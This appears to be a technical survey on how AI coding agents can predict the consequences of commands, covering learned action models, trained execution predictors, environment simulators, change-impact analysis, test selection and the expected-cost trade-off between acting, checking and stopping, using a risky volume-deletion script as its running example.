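preconditions = s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ s₃ = {present, no backups}

effects = (s₁′ − s₁) ∪ (s₂′ − s₂) ∪ (s₃′ − s₃) = {gone}

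Run 2 showed that the volume need not be in the US, and run 3 that it need not belong to staging.

Suppose the provider's real rule requires only that the volume exists, and deletion also destroys any backups stored on it, as Crane reported of Railway. The three runs could not show that deletion destroys backups, because there were none to lose. But "no backups" was true in every run, so it is still a precondition, and the model does not allow the deletion of a volume that has any. In general, a missed effect can only set a fact to a value that it already had in every run, and the learner keeps that value as a precondition. Any plan the model allows will therefore work as predicted.

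The drawback is that the learner rules out some actions that would work. For example, it requires a volume to have no backups before deletion, although the provider would delete one that has them. If someone else deletes such a volume and the record is added to the learner's data, the learner drops the precondition and adds the loss of backups as an effect. It cannot use an action that nobody has recorded.

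In this method, an action is "safe" if it runs and has the predicted effects on the listed facts. A safe action can still be harmful. After run 3, for example, the model permits deleting production volumes because one such deletion succeeded.

The proof also depends on assumptions that software often violates:

- The record shows every relevant fact before and after each action, without errors.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing else changes the state meanwhile.
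- Preconditions are simple lists of facts that must all hold.
- Effects do not depend on further conditions.

Stern and Juba also bound the number of recorded plans m that the learner needs. With |A| actions, |X| variables and at most d values for each variable, the following is enough to be sure, with probability 1 − δ, of failing to find a plan for at most a share ε of similar solvable tasks:

m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

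For 10 actions, 20 yes-or-no facts and 5% for both ε and δ, the requirement is about 7,900 plans. Juba and colleagues reduced it by learning one rule for all objects of a type, so that deleting volume A also gives evidence about what deleting volume B would do. Their bound for a small delivery problem with trucks and packages is 324 plans. In experiments on twelve standard planning problems, one recorded plan was enough to recover the true rules in eleven, and the twelfth needed two. However, those problems met all the assumptions, and the researchers stopped when the learned rules matched the true ones. An agent facing an unknown system cannot check for that match.

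Later work relaxes some of the restrictions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that occur only under certain conditions, such as Railway's original recovery window, which applied only to actions taken in the dashboard. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps track of all the models that fit the record and can use them to build a cautious model like Stern and Juba's. If those models give different predictions for a planned action, the agent knows which fact to look up before acting.

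## Language models trained to predict what a command will do

A *trained predictor* is a language model trained on records of execution. It gives a prediction for any command, even one missing from those records, which Stern and Juba's learner would rule out. The rule it has learned is stored in millions or billions of parameters, so nobody can read it or correct one line of it when a provider changes its recovery window. But nobody has to describe the system by hand, and the predictor can produce outputs that are too messy to write rules for.

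### From execution records to training data

These five lines of Python work out the target of line 2 in the clean-up script:

```
def target(path, found):
    root = ""
    if found:
        root = path
    return root + "/*"
```

Python can report its own progress. As Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, explain, a programmer can register a function with `sys.settrace`. Python then calls it whenever execution reaches a new line, enters or leaves a function, or raises an exception, and passes along the current variables. For the call `target("/srv/old", True)`, the record looks like this once each statement stands next to its result:

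| Statement | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| `def target(path, found):` | `path = "/srv/old"`, `found = True` |
| `root = ""` | `root = ""`, the rest unchanged |
| `if found:` | All unchanged |
| `root = path` | `root = "/srv/old"`, the rest unchanged |
| `return root + "/*"` | Returns `"/srv/old/*"` |

A training example consists of the source code followed by this record. The model learns to continue the text from any point, so it has to predict both values and statements. In this example `found` is true, so after `if found:` the model should continue with `root = path`. If `found` were false, it should skip to the last line and return `/*`. Nobody has to label the examples, because the interpreter supplies the right answers.

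Records of shell commands contain less information. A terminal log shows each command and its output, but a change to a file appears only if a later command prints it.

### Code World Model and its errors

Early tests required models to predict only the final result. In CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model sees a short Python function and predicts either the output for a given input or an input that produces a given output. Some researchers were already training models on the intermediate steps. In 2021, Nye and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote out intermediate states than when they predicted the output directly.

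Meta applied this idea on a much larger scale in Code World Model (*CWM*, Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025), which has 32 billion parameters. The model's training data includes traces of more than 120 million Python functions and of the unit tests in more than 21,000 repository images (copies of software projects that are ready to run). The team also recorded 3 million sessions in which a language model tried to fix bugs in such projects with shell commands and edits. They kept the sessions whether or not the repair worked, because they wanted the model to learn how the environment responds.

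The Python traces leave out global variables and external side effects, such as file deletion. The model's main evidence about such effects comes from the recorded bug-fixing sessions. The team trained on a random sample of about half the environment's replies in those sessions, because the replies varied little.

The finished model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output questions. It also resolved 65.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, when it could make several attempts and submit the best. The SWE-bench score measures code repair, which may improve even if prediction does not.

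Rahmani tested the same model on the same 800 output questions and got 85.0%. The two figures probably differ because of how the model answered. It can reason in ordinary language before answering or just write out a trace, as it did in Rahmani's tests. Some traces ran out of space before reaching an answer, because a trace that repeats the variables after every statement gets long quickly. This happened to 0.8% of the traces on these questions and 4.1% on programs from HumanEval, another set of short Python problems.

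Most of the remaining errors involved strings, which made up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Rahmani attributes this to how the model splits text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but in `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model asked to split the string at the separator cannot find it. Paths, volume identifiers and most shell output are also strings, so a model that scores well on numbers and lists may still predict the results of shell commands poorly.

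Rahmani also rewrote the programs the model got wrong so that each intermediate value appeared in the trace. This raised the CRUXEval score to 90.4%, but it makes long traces even longer.

Beck and colleagues shorten the traces instead. Their "neural debugger" takes ordinary debugger commands, such as "step over this call" or "continue to line 40", and predicts the variables' values where the program would next pause, without writing out the steps in between. The 32-billion-parameter version predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main commands and scored 83.2% on CRUXEval's output questions.

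The neural debugger can also run backwards, from a result to a state that could have produced it. An agent could use it to look for inputs that would make `target` return `/*`. It offers plausible examples without the guarantee that a weakest-precondition calculation gives. It found a correct input for 66.5% of CRUXEval's questions.

### Simulating a terminal, a phone or a website

Agents mostly need to predict replies from systems whose variables they cannot see. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents predictors for seven settings: terminals, software projects, tools called through MCP, web search, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. For the last three, the models predict a text description of the screen. The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained in three stages:

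1. Continued pre-training on recorded interactions and specialist texts teaches the model how environments respond.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reason about the next state before predicting it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate predictions, using a mixture of fixed rules and a grading rubric.

The accompanying test, AgentWorldBench, covers the seven settings with 2,170 items taken from real sessions of five leading models. Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.71 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 58.25.

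These figures are average ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the official scoring procedure. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with the real reply and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The ratings are then converted to a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged. A prediction that scored 0 for factuality and 75 on the other four dimensions would average 60, which is higher than either model's overall score. Factuality was the weakest dimension.

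Predictions of content that already existed in the environment, such as the text of an unopened file, only had to be plausible. This is fair, since the model had no access to that content. But an agent about to run the clean-up script most needs to know what is actually in the directory. If the agent asks what `ls` would show there, an invented list of old project files could earn good marks even if the directory contains a customer's mounted disk.

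Invented content can be an advantage when training other agents. One prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* tells the model to simulate a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large installation fails halfway through. Such failures are rare in ordinary sessions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that agents trained with controlled simulations improved more than agents trained in real environments alone. However, a training simulator only needs to simulate machines that could exist, so even a very good one may poorly predict what a command will do on a particular machine.

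### Choosing what to predict and what to run

A predictor doesn't have to replace the whole system. Four projects from 2026 divide the work differently:

- Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, replace the containers in which coding agents normally run programs and tests.
- Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, predict how machine-learning programs will turn out, since running one can take hours.
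- Long and colleagues build a simulator called Trace2Env from old logs, without training a new model.
- Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, predict what single shell commands print.

| Project | What the model predicts | What runs for real | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Output, error messages and exit codes of programs, and final test reports | Browsing and editing files | Agents trained with it resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified |
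| Ko and colleagues | A program's whole terminal output, its error type and its validation score | The program chosen from several candidates, or only some of these | 77.9% of outputs matched the real ones |
| Long and colleagues | The next reply and any lasting change of state | Nothing | Average judged score of 75.9, against 69.5 for ordinary prompting |
| Ragsdale and Boppana | The output of one command | Nothing | Average text similarity of 0.81 |

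The results are on four different scales, so they don't rank the predictors.

SWE-World's figure measures the agents' success, not the accuracy of the predictions. Training with predicted feedback raised one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 55.0%, which suggests that the predictions were good enough to learn from. But the predictor's input includes the correct fix for the bug, which is hidden from the agent, and a stronger model's analysis of the bug. No agent has this information before a new action, and the predictor can infer a lot by comparing the agent's fix with the correct one.

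Running the file operations for real is the more transferable part of the design. Commands such as `ls` and `grep` use almost no compute, and a prediction that included a nonexistent file could mislead the agent for the rest of the session. Edits are also real, so the predictor always works from the actual code. Li and colleagues' method reads the live system before each prediction for similar reasons.

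MLE-World comes closest to measuring how accurately a model can predict a program's output without running it. Ko and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions. The model's input includes the program, the installed packages with their versions, a summary of the data and the time limit. On 1,700 new programs, 77.9% of its predicted outputs matched the real ones, according to a language-model judge that agreed with human labels 96.7% of the time. The best general-purpose model they tried reached 41.1%. Copying the output of the most similar training program reached only 28.0%, so the model had learned more than how to match similar programs.

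All 1,700 programs were written for competitions included in the model's training data. On three competitions left out of training, the model matched 53.3% of outputs, compared with 42.1% for the best general-purpose model. A predictor trained on a company's own logs should show a similar drop on services missing from those logs.

The model also gives a confidence score, which is the probability it assigns to its predicted error type (or to "no error"). Its predictions were right more often when this score was high. Ko and colleagues therefore had the search accept confident predictions and run the program when confidence was low. The search also ran any program with a new best predicted score. This cut real running time by 30% to 40%, and the quality of the final solutions stayed about the same. Running a program when in doubt is sensible if it only uses a few hours of computing, but doubt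 about the clean-up script is a reason not to run it.

Trace2Env works from old logs alone. A language model first turns them into a "worldbook", which holds the available actions, general rules and the recorded examples behind them. During a simulation, a second agent consults the worldbook and keeps a separate record of the current session's state. If a session deletes `report.txt`, the command prints nothing, but Trace2Env records the change, so a later `cat report.txt` returns an error. Like the softbots of the 1990s, it treats a missing entry as unknown rather than false.

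The worldbook that Long and colleagues built from 20 logged terminal sessions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's judged score from 55.8 to 65.4. Most of the worldbook's benefit came from its recorded examples. Adding examples to the lists of actions and state variables improved the score by about 2.5 points, while adding rules without examples did not help. An agent with a limited context should therefore keep some original log entries rather than summarize them all.

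The shell-output study uses much smaller models, of 60 to 600 million parameters, which learn from a million recorded commands on one target system. One use is in honeypots, fake systems that keep intruders busy. To save the model from generating standard wording, a selector picks a template from a large collection and the model fills in the gaps. Ragsdale and Boppana measure the result by edit similarity:

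similarity = 1 − (edits needed to correct the prediction) / (length of the longer text)

A prediction can be very similar to the real output and still contain an important error. Suppose a command prints `services: 3` for the number of services using a volume, and the model predicts `services: 0`. One of eleven characters is wrong, so the similarity is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91, which is higher than the study's average. But an agent relying on this prediction would wrongly conclude that it could safely delete the volume.

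Their separate scores for the gaps are more useful here, because the gaps hold most of what varies between runs. Even with the best available template, similarity within the gaps fell from 0.86 for gaps of up to 16 characters to 0.51 for those over 256. The study also treats each command on its own, so one command's changes don't carry over to the next.

### Predicting failures

Because most commands in everyday logs succeed, a predictor can look better than it is. If 95% of the commands in a log succeeded, a predictor that always forecast success would be right 95% of the time but miss every failure.

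Ko and colleagues kept failed runs in their training data because, they argue, a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which is where a search needs it most. This is their rationale for the design, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. In their data, 52.3% of the programs crashed and another 7.0% ran out of time.

Failures were harder to predict than clean runs. MLE-World matched the output of 86.8% of clean runs, 76.0% of crashes and 46.1% of runs that timed out or were interrupted. Its accuracy on failures depended a lot on whether the cause was visible in the program. It identified every syntax error, but named the right error type for only half of the 26 index errors, in which a program asks for an item that a list or table doesn't have. Running time depends on the amount of data and the size of the model being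 trained, so someone reading the program can estimate it only roughly.

Only some general-purpose models leaned towards predicting success. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model built for programming, correctly predicted 43.2% of clean runs but only 20.2% of crashes. DeepSeek's model, which reasoned at length before answering, correctly predicted 59.6% of clean runs and 58.8% of crashes.

A log with many crashes can still leave out the failures an agent most needs to foresee, because a run counts as a failure in these records only if it ends in an error. When line 2 empties the wrong directory, it prints nothing and exits normally, so a log would record it as a success. A predictor can learn to recognise harm only if someone has recorded what the command destroyed.

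### Errors over several steps

An agent that simulates a sequence of commands relies on each predicted state to predict the next. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that all n steps come out right is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 95%:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To get all 20 right nine times in ten, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Errors in a simulation are rarely independent, so average accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many whole runs are correct. If every 20-step run contains exactly one mistake, accuracy is 95% but no run is entirely correct. If 19 out of 20 runs are perfect and the last is wrong at every step, accuracy is still 95%, but 95% of runs are perfect. The second pattern could arise when a predictor models most services well but applies the wrong rule to one of them.

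In other cases one mistake causes the next. Tests such as AgentWorldBench don't measure this, because they give the predictor the true history before each step. Long and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player moves household objects. An agent that completed 93% of tasks in the real game appeared to complete 97% when a prompted language model simulated the game. When the researchers replayed the actions from the simulation in the real game, only 3% of tasks succeeded.

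In one example, the agent used a form of `put` that the game does not support. The prompted model wrongly predicted that the command would work, and its later predictions were all consistent with that error, so checking the simulation for contradictions would not have exposed it. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would change, and the agent went on to find the right command. Across all the ALFWorld tasks, 88% succeeded in Trace2Env's simulation and 85% on replay. The gap was wider in SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments, where 87.5% succeeded in simulation and 60% on replay.

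Some operations also become harder in combination. Rahmani chose 15 string functions that Code World Model handled correctly 95.3% of the time on average, and nested them in random combinations. The table compares its accuracy with what independent errors would give:

| Functions nested | If errors were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

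The model got every combination of five functions right on numbers, lists and other non-string data, although Rahmani tried only ten combinations for each type. It probably did worse on strings because each string function changes how the text divides into tokens, which makes the next function's input harder to process.

Another of Rahmani's experiments separates errors in copying a program's statements from errors in carrying them out. The program repeatedly shuffles the values of five variables, and the model has to give the final values after up to 128 shuffles. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because it miscopied a statement and then correctly carried out the wrong one. When Rahmani supplied the right statement at every step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 shuffles, which would mean about 99.9% accuracy per step if the errors were independent.

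An agent that plans its own commands already knows which one comes next, so it avoids the miscopying problem between commands. The problem returns when a command starts a long program whose statements the predictor has to follow by itself. The agent can keep an early mistake from carrying through to the end by running harmless steps for real or by checking the live state between predictions.

### Whether capable agents already contain a transition model

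Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned how its environment works. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a proof of this by Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025), which covers agents that can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of smaller ones. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, one can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

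The method is to offer the agent pairs of goals. One goal might be that an action leads to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, and the other that it does so more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. If P is the true probability, P̂ the estimate, n the length of the goals and δ the agent's maximum rate of failure relative to the best agent, then:

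|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of an outcome whose true probability is 0.5 is off by at most about 0.07.

The same bound allows serious mistakes about rare outcomes. If an action destroys a production database 1% of the time, the model's estimate of that probability can be off by as much as 1.5 percentage points. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still contain a model in which the loss never happens.

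The result also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other. Permanent deletion violates the second assumption, because no later action can restore the data. The theorem applies only to agents that perform well on the whole range of goals. A coding agent's users may never give it a task that depends on where a provider stores its backups, so success at nearly all their tasks would not be evidence that the agent can predict how deleting a volume affects those backups.

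## Predicting which other components a change will break

An agent can correctly predict that its command will succeed and still break a service it never looks at. Large systems consist of many *components*, such as services, libraries and databases, and different teams often maintain them. Before changing one component, the agent needs to know which others the change will break.

### A renamed field

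In a hypothetical example, a car-rental company runs four services. One of them, `bookings`, stores reservations in a database table, and the other three depend on it. A developer renames the field `customer` to `customer_id`, both in the table and in the replies that `bookings` sends to other services.

| Dependent | How it uses `bookings` | Link in the dependency graph | After the rename |
|---|---|---|---|
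| `invoices` | Calls its API and reads `customer` | Yes | Broken |
| `calendar` | Calls its API but reads only the dates | Yes | Working |
| `reports` | Reads `customer` straight from the table | No | Broken |

The tests for `bookings` all pass because the developer updated them with the code and they don't involve any other service. Even the tests for `invoices` may pass if they use a stand-in for `bookings` that still sends the old field. Such failures do reach customers. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Spotify's September 2026 report of an automated library upgrade that passed the existing safety checks but failed after deployment.

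The *affected set* of an action consists of the components whose working condition changes when the agent carries it out. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, call it the blast set. Let h(v) be the condition of component v (working or broken) before action a in state s, and h′(v) its condition afterwards:

B(s, a) = { v : h′(v) ≠ h(v) }

For the rename, B is {`invoices`, `reports`}. The link from `reports` to the table is a *hidden dependency*, one that the available dependency graph does not show. The tool that built the graph did not detect this link because `reports` assembles its database query at runtime. A graph that recorded only calls between services would also have omitted the volume that PocketOS's staging and production environments shared.

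### Following the dependency graph

*Change-impact analysis*, the subject of a 1996 book by Shawn Bohner and Robert Arnold, looks for everything a change might affect. Its simplest form, *reachability*, has four steps:

1. Build a graph that links each component to whatever it uses, based on package lists, import statements, API calls and database queries in the code.
2. Find the items in the graph that the change modifies.
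3. Follow the links backwards to the components that use those items, then to the components that use those, and so on.
4. Mark every component reached.

*Regression-test selection* uses the same idea to avoid running a whole test suite after every edit. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) defines a *safe* method as one that selects the existing tests whose execution the edit could affect. Tools such as Ekstazi do this by recording which files each test depends on. The guarantee covers only the dependencies that the tool records. A test of `reports` that reads the shared table never opens a file belonging to `bookings`, so a file-based tool would skip it.

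For the rename, reachability marks `invoices` and `calendar`. Here *precision* is the share of marked components that really break, and recall is the share of broken components that the method marked:

precision = 1/2

recall = 1/2

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.5

Marking `calendar`, which tolerates the change, lowered precision, and missing `reports` lowered recall. The first error causes a needless check, while the second leaves a service broken. Marking all three dependents would raise F1 to 0.8, but this only works in a small system. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services, according to Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*. If a change there broke two of them, marking every service would give a precision below 0.001.

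A more careful analysis could clear `calendar` by checking which fields it reads. The missing link is harder to deal with, because two systems can have the same graph and respond differently to the same change. Suppose that in one in five systems with this graph, `reports` secretly reads the renamed field and breaks. A forecast of probability p then has an average squared error of:

0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²

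Reachability in effect forecasts p = 0, which gives an error of 0.20. The best forecast is p = 0.2, which still has an error of 0.16. Su and colleagues show that every predictor limited to the graph and the change has such a minimum error. Reducing the error further requires other information, such as a database log that records `reports` querying the table.

### Training a model on executed changes

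Su and colleagues train a language model on the results of changes made in systems they could reset, rather than relying on the graph alone. They call the trained model a Software World Model.

First, a program collects outcomes by restoring a system to a known state, applying one change, and recording which components break. It then restores the same state and tries an alternative. For the car-rental company, the alternatives might be renaming the field, adding a new field while keeping the old one, and deleting the field. Ordinary logs show only one change from each state, so a harmless result could be due either to a good change or to a starting state in which other changes would also have been harmless. When several changes are tried from the same state, any difference in damage comes from the changes.

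Executing a change takes time, so the changes to try should be chosen carefully. One strategy favours changes that differ from those already tried, where trained models are uncertain and their predictions disagree with the graph. With 100 executed changes, agents trained on this strategy's choices reached an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.399 for random choice. With 360, random choice did slightly better, so the strategy mainly helps when few changes can be executed.

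The model then learns to predict the outcomes from a text description of the change, the nearby part of the dependency graph and the known condition of the components. It predicts which components will break, whether the changed repository's own tests will detect the breakage, and which kind of dependency link the breakage will spread through. After a short phase of training on examples, reinforcement learning rewards the model mainly for the F1 score of its predicted set of broken components, which a program calculates from the real outcome.

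In the main experiment, a trained model with 3 billion parameters acts as the agent. Given a change that is about to go out, it first lists the components it expects to break, and then chooses which of them to update in advance. Its score, which the paper calls return, is:

score = 1 − 0.25 × (components left broken) − 0.05 × (components updated in advance + 1)

For the rename, an agent that updated `invoices` and `reports` would score 0.85. An agent that followed the graph would update `invoices` and `calendar` and score 0.60, and one that updated nothing would score 0.45.

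### How well the trained model predicts

The study used synthetic and real test systems. Each synthetic system has four to seven services, and a program uses set rules to determine what breaks. Each real system consists of an open-source library and packages that depend on it, such as Marshmallow, a Python library for converting data, and four of its dependents. In the real systems, a breakage is a failure in a dependent's own tests after a change that passed the library's tests.

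| Measure | Tested on | Comparison | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the affected set | 90 changes to synthetic systems | Reachability: 0.431 | 0.571 |
| F1 where hidden dependencies were involved | Synthetic systems | Reachability: 0.189 | 0.304 |
| F1 where hidden dependencies were involved | 137 changes to real libraries | Reachability: 0.137 | 0.198 |
| Agent's score | 40 tasks in synthetic systems | Same agent, untrained: 0.721 | 0.773 |
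| Agent's score | Real libraries | Same agent, untrained: 0.453 | 0.613 |

The F1 figures come from companion experiments, which used a half-billion-parameter model and different sets of changes from those used for the agents' scores. The table therefore doesn't show that better prediction caused the agents' better scores, although the 3-billion-parameter agent did also list more of the affected components after training.

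Predictions can also help an agent choose between alternative changes. When Su and colleagues used reachability to pick the safest of several changes, the chosen change broke on average 1.43 more services than the best one available. When they used the trained model, it broke 0.59 more. Reachability does badly here because it marks the same dependents whether the developer renames a field or changes it in a way those dependents tolerate.

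Reachability was still better at predicting failures along links that the graph records. The trained model was better at predicting failures through hidden dependencies, but 96% of its false alarms and 85% of the failures it missed were also in components that the graph doesn't reach. It makes sense to keep the graph's predictions and treat the ones the model adds as possibilities to check.

The model's F1 of 0.198 on real hidden dependencies is low. It scored 0.142, about the same as reachability, before the researchers added a description of how each dependent uses the changed function. The synthetic systems are easier because each link removed from their graphs leaves a weaker clue, such as a configuration entry with the other service's address. A real program that reads a table it doesn't own may leave no such clue. The researchers also chose how often to hide links. For example, they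 hid 60% of the reads from shared databases, and a different rate would have changed reachability's score.

The model's input holds 30 links by default. When the researchers added links that appear only at run time, accuracy fell because the new links took space from others. Doubling the limit raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.592. The model can't use a relevant link that is in the graph but left out of its input.

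### How much of the gain comes from prediction

The score increase on real libraries, from 0.453 to 0.613, is the largest in the study, but little of it comes from preventing failures. Training reduced the number of broken components per task from 0.387 to 0.309, which adds only about 0.02 points (0.25 × 0.078). Under the published formula, the other 0.14 points would mean that the agent made nearly three fewer updates per task. The untrained agent would then have made about eight updates per task, although the library groups described in the paper have only four dependents each. The scoring on real libraries needs clarification before anyone relies on this increase.

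Some of the gain may come from extra training in general. Su and colleagues also trained 3-billion-parameter versions of Code World Model and Qwen-AgentWorld, which predict observations instead of breakages. These scored 0.548 and 0.571 on the real libraries, so the Qwen-AgentWorld version achieved about three-quarters of the gain. The study has no control in which the same agent gets ordinary fine-tuning, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they would need one to isolate the benefit of learning consequences.

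On the 90 synthetic changes, logistic regression, a basic statistical method, had the highest F1. It used features such as the type of change and the number of links between components. Its success is less surprising given that fixed rules for each type of change generated the breakages. Learning from executed changes clearly helped, but the synthetic results don't show that this learning requires a language model.

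In another experiment on 40 synthetic tasks, checking every dependent scored higher than predicting which ones would break. Checking everything scored 0.826 with a penalty of 0.01 points per check and 0.780 with a penalty of 0.02. Plans based on the model's estimated probabilities of breakage scored 0.757, and plans based on reachability scored 0.685. The systems were small, so checking everything took only a few checks. Prediction should become more useful as the number of dependents or the penalty per check grows, but the experiment did not include systems with hundreds of services.

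### Predicting which tests will fail

Companies with large test suites can use *predictive test selection*, in which a model estimates how likely each test is to fail after a change. Developers then run the tests most likely to fail first, or run only those. This method doesn't need a complete dependency graph, which is hard to build when a system uses several programming languages and communication protocols.

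Such models usually learn from past test failures. In *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026) compared a model of this kind with one that learns from which tests and code developers changed in the same commit (a saved set of edits). If people repeatedly edit a test and a file together, the two are probably connected, even if no graph shows the link. Both models also use clues such as similar file names and shared words in the code.

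The researchers tested both on recorded runs from BMW's autonomous-driving software, the code-analysis product Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. Each project has more than a million lines of code. They measured the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), which is about 0.5 for a random order and higher when failing tests come earlier in the ranking.

| Ranking method | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
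|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Model trained on shared commits | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity between changed code and test code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

BMW's suite has 6,091 tests, so a failing test ranks about 240th on average with a score of 0.96 and about 550th with 0.91. That is good enough to reveal failures sooner, but skipping the rest of the suite is still unsafe because a few failing tests may rank near the bottom even when the average is good.

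Past failures help prediction partly because some tests fail repeatedly. Without the recent failure-rate features, the first model's score on GitLab dropped from 0.98 to 0.88. Across the test data, 39% of failing tests had no earlier recorded failure, and these are the cases where developers would learn something new from a forecast. Failure records are also noisy. In JabRef, an open-source reference manager, over 90% of 1,065 failures came from *flaky* tests, which can pass or fail without any change to the code.

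Jungwirth and colleagues examined the changes where the commit-trained model ranked failing tests worse than a random order would. In two cases at BMW, the failing test covered a large part of the system and nobody had changed that test during the study period, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. In one Teamscale case, the code and the failing test were linked only very indirectly. In all 25 cases at GitLab, the failures were already present on the main branch, so the new change had not caused them.

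Even a perfect ranking covers only the tests that exist, so if nobody has written a test that runs `reports` against the current table, no selection method can reveal that the rename breaks it. People also often discover links between changes late. *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* (2025) found that developers of OpenStack, a cloud platform, often declared that one change depended on another only during code review or after a build had failed.

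### Library updates

When an agent updates a library, the change comes from outside, and the agent has to find what it breaks in its own code. *BreakGuard* (2026) cites an estimate by Xavier and colleagues that about 15% of library updates introduce breaking changes. Such a change won't necessarily break a given program, which may never use the altered function. Tests are an unreliable way to find out, because developers mostly test their own logic rather than testing the library's behaviour directly.

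Compilers catch some of these failures. BUMP, a collection of 571 updates that broke Java projects, includes 243 (43%) that failed to compile, according to *Byam* (2025). *Byam* studied 103 of these. The median update caused errors in one file, but one update caused 91 errors in 15 files.

Luo and colleagues tested how well coding agents repair such damage, using 203 real updates that required changes to the source code. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Copilot command-line tool, completed 49.3% of them. Current agents may do better, because newer models already existed (the researchers used one, GPT-6 Astra, to settle disagreements about why runs had failed). The benchmark measures repair rather than prediction and includes only updates known to break something, but an agent has to find all the affected code before it can finish a repair. The most common fault, present in 36.5% of failed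 runs, was that the agent updated some of the affected places and missed others.

In one task, a new version of a GitLab library changed identifiers from one integer type to another. Two agents updated the code that called the library but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. In another task, a database engine began to raise an error when a sum became too large. Both agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, although the hidden tests required the new error. When the researchers told the two best agents to read the migration guide and search the whole repository for affected code, one completed 115 updates, up from 100, and the other completed 105, up from 99, a gain small enough to be chance.

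## Deciding whether to act, check further or stop

Suppose an agent has examined the code, the documentation and the live system, and still estimates a 2% chance that a production service needs the volume in line 3 of the clean-up script. It can delete the volume, keep it and continue paying for it, or run another check first. The usual way to choose is to compare the expected loss from each option.

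### Three expected costs

Let p be the chance that the deletion does harm, and L the loss if it does. Let a be the loss from choosing a safer alternative, which here is keeping the volume for another year and in other cases may be stopping with the task unfinished. Let c be the loss from checking first, for example by doing another read, asking a colleague or running a preview, in which a tool shows what it would change. The check catches a share q of the harmful cases and gives no false alarms.

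An agent that checks first always pays c. With probability pq, the deletion would be harmful and the check reveals it, so the agent also pays for the alternative. With probability p(1 − q), the check misses the harm, and the agent deletes the volume and loses L. The expected costs are therefore:

delete now: pL

keep the volume: a

check first: c + pqa + p(1 − q)L

Take p = 0.02, L = $50,000, a = $200, c = $5 and q = 0.9 (all invented):

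delete now: 0.02 × 50,000 = $1,000

keep the volume: $200

check first: 5 + 3.60 + 100 = $108.60

So the agent should check. If the check finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of harm to p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) = 0.002 / 0.982, or about 0.2%. The expected loss from deleting the volume is then about $102, less than the $200 for keeping it, so the agent can delete it.

Now suppose the loss would be $500,000. Even after a clean check, deleting the volume would carry an expected loss of about $1,018, five times the cost of keeping it. The agent would keep the volume whatever the check showed, so even a cheap check isn't worth running. With the other numbers fixed, deleting at once is cheapest for losses below about $480, checking first is cheapest for losses from there up to about $95,700, and keeping the volume is cheapest for larger losses.

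A better check could change the answer for the $500,000 volume, but only if it caught more than 98% of the harmful cases. Two checks that each catch 90% would also be enough if they miss different cases. Listing the services twice with the same token would not meet this condition, because both lists omit the same services. With two suitable checks, running the second only if the first finds no problem gives an expected cost of about $114. An agent that considers one check at a time would never find this option, because the first check alone isn't worth its cost. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a related choice, in which a weaker model decides whether to hand a task to a stronger one. Its simulations also show a gap between a rule that looks one step ahead and the best possible rule.

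If the check wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless cases, its cost rises by (1 − p)fa. For f = 0.1 in the $50,000 example, that adds $19.60, and checking still has the lowest cost.

### Which dependent components to protect

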